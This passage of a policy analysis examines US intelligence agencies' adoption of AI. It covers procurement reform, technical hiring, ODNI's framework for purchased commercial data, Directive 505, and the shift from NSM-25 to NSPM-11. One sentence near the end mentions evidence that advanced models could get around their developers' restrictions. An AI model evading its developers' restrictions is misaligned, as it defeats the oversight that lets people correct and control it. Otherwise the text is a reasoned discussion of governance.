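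Stone's larger proposals needed new powers or new kinds of funding. "Other transaction authority" lets an agency make certain agreements outside the normal procurement rules. A "commercial solutions opening" lets it describe a broad problem and invite companies to propose solutions, for contracts of up to $100 million. Stone also proposed an unclassified "sandbox", cut off from working systems, where agencies could try products with their developers within weeks or months. This would have provided a place for the independent testing Dixon wanted. Stone asked Congress for a single software budget that agencies could spend on any stage of a project, and for funds that do not expire.

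GovCon Wire's report of the May 2022 speech mentions none of these. ODNI did not necessarily ignore them, since Beieler had said seven months earlier that it was seeking other transaction authority. Congress also largely controlled the money. As a former budget director of the House intelligence committee, Dixon would have known the problem well, but could not have fixed it from ODNI.

### What changed by 2026

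Agencies have since gained some of the powers Stone wanted. The NGA was using a commercial solutions opening by May 2024, according to USGIF's *GEOINT 2024 Keynote* (2024), and the 2025 data consortium solicitation used other transaction authority. The NGA also buys AI-enabled analysis of satellite images through the Luno programme. In May 2026 it was trying to open such programmes to more companies, according to SpaceNews' *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*.

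The CIA announced the most ambitious reform on 9 February 2026. *The Intelligence Community’s Acquisition Revolution*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe calling it "a radical shift towards a culture of speed, agility, and innovation". The article welcomes the plan but notes that bold announcements in Washington often run into entrenched procedures.

Efstathia Fragogiannis came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run the CIA's procurement in November 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies ‘Operate in the Gray’ to Accelerate Acquisition*, Fragogiannis told the 2026 Intelligence and National Security Summit that the CIA had cut its average acquisition time from two or three years to six months, partly by holding fewer reviews. That cut is far larger than anyone could expect from automated close-out. But Fragogiannis had been in the post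 for about a year at most, and if the average covers only purchases that began and ended in that time, it leaves out any that took longer.

Even if the claimed improvement is real, it speeds up contracting, not the budget process. In the invented example, cutting the contract stage from 24 months to six would reduce the total from 60 months to 42, with 36 of them spent waiting for money.

The NSA's experience supports Stone on this point. Tammy Griffith, its senior acquisition executive, told the same summit that the agency had a "cash flow problem". Software companies want payment for a full year, but when Congress has not passed a budget by 1 October, the government runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that may provide only a few weeks' money. The NSA now sensibly works around this limit by making software awards in January, when it is more likely to have a full year's funds.

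Some buyers also still lack the information they need. GAO's *National Security Space* (2026) found that some officials in the Space Force, itself part of the intelligence community, hesitated to buy commercial data because of licence costs and restrictions they believed applied. An informal working group could have resolved many of these concerns, but the officials did not belong to it and information about it was hard to find. Dixon's 2022 remedy of shared terms and advice was aimed at this kind of problem.

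### Finding and keeping technical staff

Very little of what Dixon said about staff concerns AI. At INSA in August 2023, she called for a workforce that understood the data and knew how to write the necessary algorithms, according to Broadband Breakfast. The article does not specify how many such people the agencies needed or whether they would be employees or contractors. At GEOINT 2024, Dixon said analysts needed training to check their sources because false information was increasing.

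An agency that plans to buy algorithms may still need staff who can write them. NSCAI, the national commission on AI and security that Congress set up, rejected the idea that the government should outsource all its development. An agency without technical staff would also struggle to carry out the independent tests Dixon asked for, and would have to trust the seller.

Dixon did a lot of recruiting in person. Moody describes a visit to the Colorado School of Mines in April 2022. *PDDNI Visits NYC for 9/11 Reflections, Academic Engagements* (Moody, 2022) describes one to a New York engineering school and a science high school that September. Dixon also met students at Virginia Tech (2023). Secrecy was one reason for these trips. Dixon told *Washingtonian* magazine that it "makes it hard for advertising" (Beaujon, 2022). There are no figures for how many students joined as a result, and a high-school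 student who met Dixon in 2022 would probably not have finished a degree by 2026. The results of internships are clearer. In December 2020, while still at the NGA, Dixon said that about 70% of its interns went on to full-time jobs there (MilitarySpot, 2020).

*Inspired to Serve* (Marcellus, 2024) reports a talk at Carnegie Mellon University in which Dixon acknowledged that public service is not known for high salaries, but offered tuition support, childcare subsidies and meaningful work. Dixon also invited people in mid-career to move over from industry. Kimberly King of the DIA said in a September 2024 webinar that the government could not match private pay, but that a supplement for technical staff had become "a really powerful recruiting tool", according to Federal News Network. NSCAI blamed recruitment problems less on pay than on the belief, often correct, that technical people in government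 cannot do meaningful work with modern tools. If so, slow procurement also harms recruitment by delaying access to those tools.

Keeping staff may be harder than finding them. In Nextgov's *Intel agencies are awash in young talent. But can they keep it?* (2024), one personnel official says there was more talent than the agency could take on, but the article describes retention as a continuing problem. In May 2024, Dixon warned that new data showed recruits becoming more diverse but members of minorities leaving within their first five years, according to DefenseScoop's *‘You’ve got to see it to be it’* (2024). She did not yet know whether the cause was a lack of belonging or of opportunities. The figures covered all staff, so they cannot show whether AI specialists were leaving faster than others.

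Hiring was still a concern in 2026, when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called it "a big issue" for intelligence in particular, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026). Young specialists can do the same work as contractors or as government employees, and Stanley said they found the contractor's job more appealing. This weakens Dixon's argument about meaningful work, because contractors serve the same mission.

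The DIA has responded partly by giving its existing staff three levels of AI training, and it expects analysts to build their own AI agents one day. ODNI also sought outside recruits, advertising in 2026 on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, for senior leaders and technical experts. They would bring the most advanced AI into use across the agencies in campaigns lasting 18 to 36 months. Projects of that length might suit the mid-career people Dixon hoped to attract from industry, who could contribute without committing to a career in government.

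## Pace, public trust and safeguards

In a talk at INSA in August 2023, Dixon said that AI was not yet as widespread as it needed to be, but that it would come "incrementally" and in a "smart way". According to Broadband Breakfast, the gradual approach was meant to improve cooperation and trust between government and companies. Dixon also said that civil liberties protections were going into the AI models as internal use grew.

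### Whether "incrementally" conflicts with faster adoption

An agency can adopt AI faster by finding more uses for it, putting each tool into service sooner, or cutting the checks a tool must pass first. Dixon clearly wanted more uses. "Incrementally" probably meant introducing each tool in stages, and the promise about civil liberties concerned the checks. On that reading, the remarks are compatible as long as the agency has enough people to do the checks.

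Safeguards would start to slow adoption noticeably when staff propose tools faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose an agency has ten reviewers who each take three months to check one tool, so they can approve 40 tools a year. If staff propose 30, each tool waits about three months, which barely slows adoption. If staff propose 80, the backlog grows by 40 tools a year, and the agency has to hire reviewers or check less. It could also sort the tools by risk. If three-quarters of them need only a two-week check, the same ten people can approve more than 100 a year.

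The phrase about building protections into the models is harder to interpret. Developers can remove names from training data or train a model to refuse to guess someone's religion, but many protections work outside the model, such as limits on who may search a database and how long an agency may keep the data. The agencies also had no common rules for AI in 2023. The Washington Times (2024) reported the following May that they had set their own limits, guided by 2020 ethics principles that included "respect the law and act with integrity". Dixon's assurance therefore depended on general privacy law and on what each agency chose to do.

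### Purchased data and the promised framework

Dixon spoke more fully about trust at the Intel Summit in September 2023. "There's a lot of suspicion of the Intelligence Community," Dixon said, according to GovCon Wire. Dixon argued that the agencies had to keep building trust with the American people as they developed AI and drew on more public information. Dixon said the data they bought from companies was a particular concern, and they would have to make both the public and Congress "more comfortable" with how they used it. ODNI was therefore working on a framework that it would publish.

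The concern arose from a declassified report on commercially available information that ODNI released in June 2023. The report found that this data covers "nearly everyone" and is as sensitive as information that once required wiretaps or physical surveillance, according to The Record. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to obtain cell phone location records. But agencies took the ruling to apply only when the government compels a company to hand over records, according to Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. Under that interpretation, they could buy similar data without a warrant. AI increases the risk to privacy because software can search the movements of millions of people, which no team of analysts could do by hand.

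ODNI (2024) released the framework on 8 May 2024, eight months after Dixon's promise and two days after the GEOINT speech. Haines issued it as Director, and it does not credit Dixon with drafting it.

Some rules in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) apply to all such data. Agencies must have a valid purpose for the data and make a reasonable effort to find out where it came from. They may not use it to disadvantage people because of their race or religion, or to act against someone solely for exercising a constitutional right.

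Stricter rules apply to "sensitive" purchases. These are datasets likely to contain a "substantial volume" of information that identifies U.S. persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents), or more than a trivial amount about matters such as their health, finances, politics or patterns of life. Before buying one, an agency must:

- establish that it has a need for the data and the legal authority to obtain it;
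- assess the risks to privacy and security, and the quality of the data;
- consider whether it could do the job with names masked or records filtered out;
- decide whether the value of the data probably outweighs the risks that remain.

The agency's head, or a senior official acting for the head, must then approve the purchase. The agency must also decide whether the data needs extra safeguards, such as requiring a senior official's approval for data mining (searching for patterns instead of looking up a known person). Each agency reports its sensitive purchases to ODNI every year, and ODNI is to report to the public every two years.

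The exemption for research could matter a good deal for AI, since training an experimental model might well qualify. Sensitive data that an agency obtains for research and development is exempt from the stricter rules if the agency notifies ODNI first and a review board oversees the work. The agency would have to complete the full assessment before using the data for anything else, but the framework does not specify whether using a model already trained on the data counts as such a use.

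Later in 2024, Haines replaced the framework with a policy memorandum of the same name, which kept nearly all of the rules and added an annual report to Congress. ODNI still listed the memorandum among its policies in late July 2026.

### What critics said of the framework

Civil liberties groups mostly thought the framework was an improvement but objected that it ruled out no category of data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group whose records request had helped get the 2023 report released, points out in *ODNI Releases Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) that agencies could still buy location and web browsing records. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of these purchases, made the same objection but called the framework "an important step forward", according to CyberScoop's *Top spy official releases principles on intel agency use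 of info*. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project wanted a ban on police purchases of Americans' data from brokers.

Just Security's more detailed analysis objects that ODNI never defined a "substantial volume", that agencies can leave privacy officials out of a decision for "operational security", and that they can waive the procedures in an emergency. It mainly argues that courts and Congress have already decided that some information requires a warrant, and that agencies should not replace that decision with their own balancing test. In April 2024, the House had passed a bill, by 219 votes to 199, to stop agencies buying some of this data.

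Two of these criticisms are a little too strong. An agency that skips the procedures in an emergency must record why and complete them promptly afterwards. Just Security also says the framework does not address whether location data is sensitive, but the framework's definitions treat long-term phone location as identifying information if someone could link it to a named person. The agency still decides how much of it is "substantial". The central objection, that an agency should go to a judge instead of buying the data, stands because better records of a purchase do not resolve it. Dixon had promised an account of how the agencies used purchased data, and ODNI published roughly that.

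### Fake imagery

Two days before the framework came out, Dixon told the GEOINT Symposium that trust "must be earned" and that the agencies must always safeguard Americans' privacy and civil liberties. She also treated trust as a question of accuracy, warning about fake imagery right after reminding the audience that the agencies had released satellite images before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

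Such a release only works if people believe the pictures. Once everyone knows that good fakes exist, a government caught massing troops can call a genuine image a forgery. Privacy rules don't help with this. An agency could publish more about how it obtained the image, but that might reveal what its satellites can do. Commercial imagery helps because outsiders can buy a picture of the same place and compare the two.

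### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) and its companion risk framework came out on 24 October 2024. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited some uses of AI, singled out "high-impact" uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The example above also sorts tools by risk.

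Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum with a speech at the National Defense University. He wanted agencies to use advanced systems soon after companies developed them, and warned that the United States could have the best team and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". He also argued that safeguards would speed adoption, because "uncertainty breeds caution" and people hesitate to use a tool they do not trust. He cited the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster.

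The argument is plausible for some safeguards. An official who knows which uses are forbidden can approve the others with less fear of blame, and a published test result may persuade a sceptical analyst. But a form that nobody reads causes delay without making anyone more confident. The railway comparison is the only evidence in Sullivan's speech, which gave no figures for how long agencies took to adopt AI with or without clear rules.

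### Intelligence Community Directive 505

Congress had already asked for something similar in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the DNI to set policies to "accelerate and increase" the adoption of AI. These policies must be consistent with the 2020 ethics principles or any that replace them. An amendment in December 2023 gave the DNI a year to write rules on subjects such as testing, audits and documentation.

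Haines signed Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January 2025, almost four weeks after the deadline and three days before leaving office. Its stated policy is to increase the use of AI while keeping to the Constitution, the law and ethical standards, which is close to the position Dixon had taken at INSA. The directive does not mention Dixon, and no source credits Dixon with helping to write it.

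The directive gives the main coordinating job to a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, whom the DNI appoints. This officer:

- advises the DNI and sets the community's overall direction on AI;
- chairs a council of the chief AI officers whom each agency must appoint;
- promotes interoperability between the agencies' AI systems, and with the Pentagon and other partners;
- writes a common framework for managing risk;
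- issues guidance on AI that uses purchased data or information about U.S. persons;
- sets up a registry of the agencies' AI models.

Each agency, rather than the officer, approves individual tools after assessing their likely impact and making sure they suit the intended use. Any training data must have been obtained lawfully. Once a tool is in service, the agency must keep testing it, audit it periodically and give staff a way to report misuse. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI, and must be able to challenge or reject its findings. They should also label data that AI produced or substantially influenced, perhaps with a watermark, unless security prevents it. These labels help readers of the agencies' own products but don't protect against foreign forgeries.

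Several provisions make adoption faster. The registry lets one agency find a model that another already uses. The directive does not apply when an agency tries out a company's product before buying it, and most of its rules do not apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified. An agency can also waive the minimum risk practices. It then has three days to tell the community's chief AI officer, who passes the waiver to ODNI's civil liberties officer. Both officers learn of the waiver after it is granted, and neither has an explicit power to block it.

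One safeguard, the rule for classifying a model's output, clearly slows agencies down. If a model might reveal classified data it was exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of all that data. An answer about public news could therefore be marked top secret because the model had been exposed to a few top secret files, unless existing classification guidance allowed staff to mark it lower. The rule protects secrets but hinders the easy sharing that Dixon wanted.

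### Policy under Dixon's successors

Tulsi Gabbard, who became DNI in February 2025, also wanted more AI. In ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), she said on 10 June 2025 that there was "so much room for growth", and proposed that ODNI buy tools for all 18 organisations to share. ODNI had used AI to help declassify tens of thousands of pages on the Kennedy assassinations, including to find details that might be sensitive for living relatives. She also said that one person with AI could go through 10,000 hours of media in an hour, a job that used to take eight people 48 hours. Those eight people cannot have watched or listened to all of it, since each would have had to cover about 26 hours of material per working hour. Gabbard called the country's founding documents the "North Star" for intelligence collection but described no specific checks on AI.

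In March 2026, ODNI was working on a policy framework and standards to speed up adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). An unnamed ODNI official also described a shared repository of authorisations. If this lets one agency rely on a security approval another has already given, it would save time without removing the check.

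President Trump made a larger change on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance, including the companion framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified this by saying that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

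The new memorandum keeps some safeguards. Agencies must test their systems, keep them controllable and hold their leaders accountable, and they may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights in practice, and that it refers to the privacy of "American citizens" although the law also protects many noncitizens. The ban on unlawful surveillance does not address Dixon's concern about purchased data, because the agencies regard those purchases as lawful.

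Commentators describe the direction of the change differently, but their readings are compatible because they compare the memorandum with different earlier policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with Biden's policy and describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with Trump's own policy of 2025 and sees a more cautious administration, partly because of evidence that advanced models could get around their developers' restrictions.

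ODNI still listed Directive 505 in mid-July 2026, under a notice that all such policies were under review. After Trump took office, ODNI had made a technical amendment to bring the directive into line with new executive orders. The directive is also based on an act of Congress, which a president cannot rescind. But it takes its minimum restrictions and risk practices from NSM-25 and the companion framework, which no longer apply. NSPM-11 called for a new governance policy within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, after which the agencies were to update their own rules, so the directive may have changed since July.

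The DNI's role in AI has also grown. In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, who succeeded Gabbard as DNI, to lead a White House task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Some of them may be uneasy about dealing with the head of the intelligence agencies, given the suspicion that Dixon described.

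### Ratcliffe's case for taking risks

CIA director John Ratcliffe argued bluntly for speed on 30 June 2026. In the CIA's prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology, because none exists, and would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct". He also said that people would still make the decisions.

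There are good arguments for adopting AI quickly. Delay can also harm people, such as those hurt in an attack that better software would have helped an analyst foresee, but reviewers of the software are unlikely to count them. Some faults appear only in real use, so a long review on paper can miss problems that a month's trial would reveal. A tool that takes three years to approve may also be obsolete by the time it arrives.

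Still, almost nobody was asking for zero risk. Directive 505 is meant to manage risk, and it allows waivers. Agencies can also correct a mistake only if someone notices it. A linguist may catch a mistranslated broadcast the same day, but a person whom a model wrongly links to a terrorist group may never learn of it and cannot complain, because the work is secret. The agency would have to find the error itself, through the kind of audits and misuse reports that Directive 505 requires.

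Adopting AI "incrementally", as Dixon put it, suits both arguments fairly well, because a trial with 20 analysts can start soon and limits the damage if the tool turns out to be bad. Dixon and Ratcliffe differed on timing, since she spoke of building in protections while use grew and he spoke of making corrections along the way. That difference hardly matters for a translation tool, but a tool that picks out individuals should have protections in place before it is used.

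Ratcliffe's own figures also suggest that checks were not the main cause of delay. Before he took over, the CIA took up to 24 months to acquire a new technology for the whole agency, and the security assessment that followed took at least nine more.
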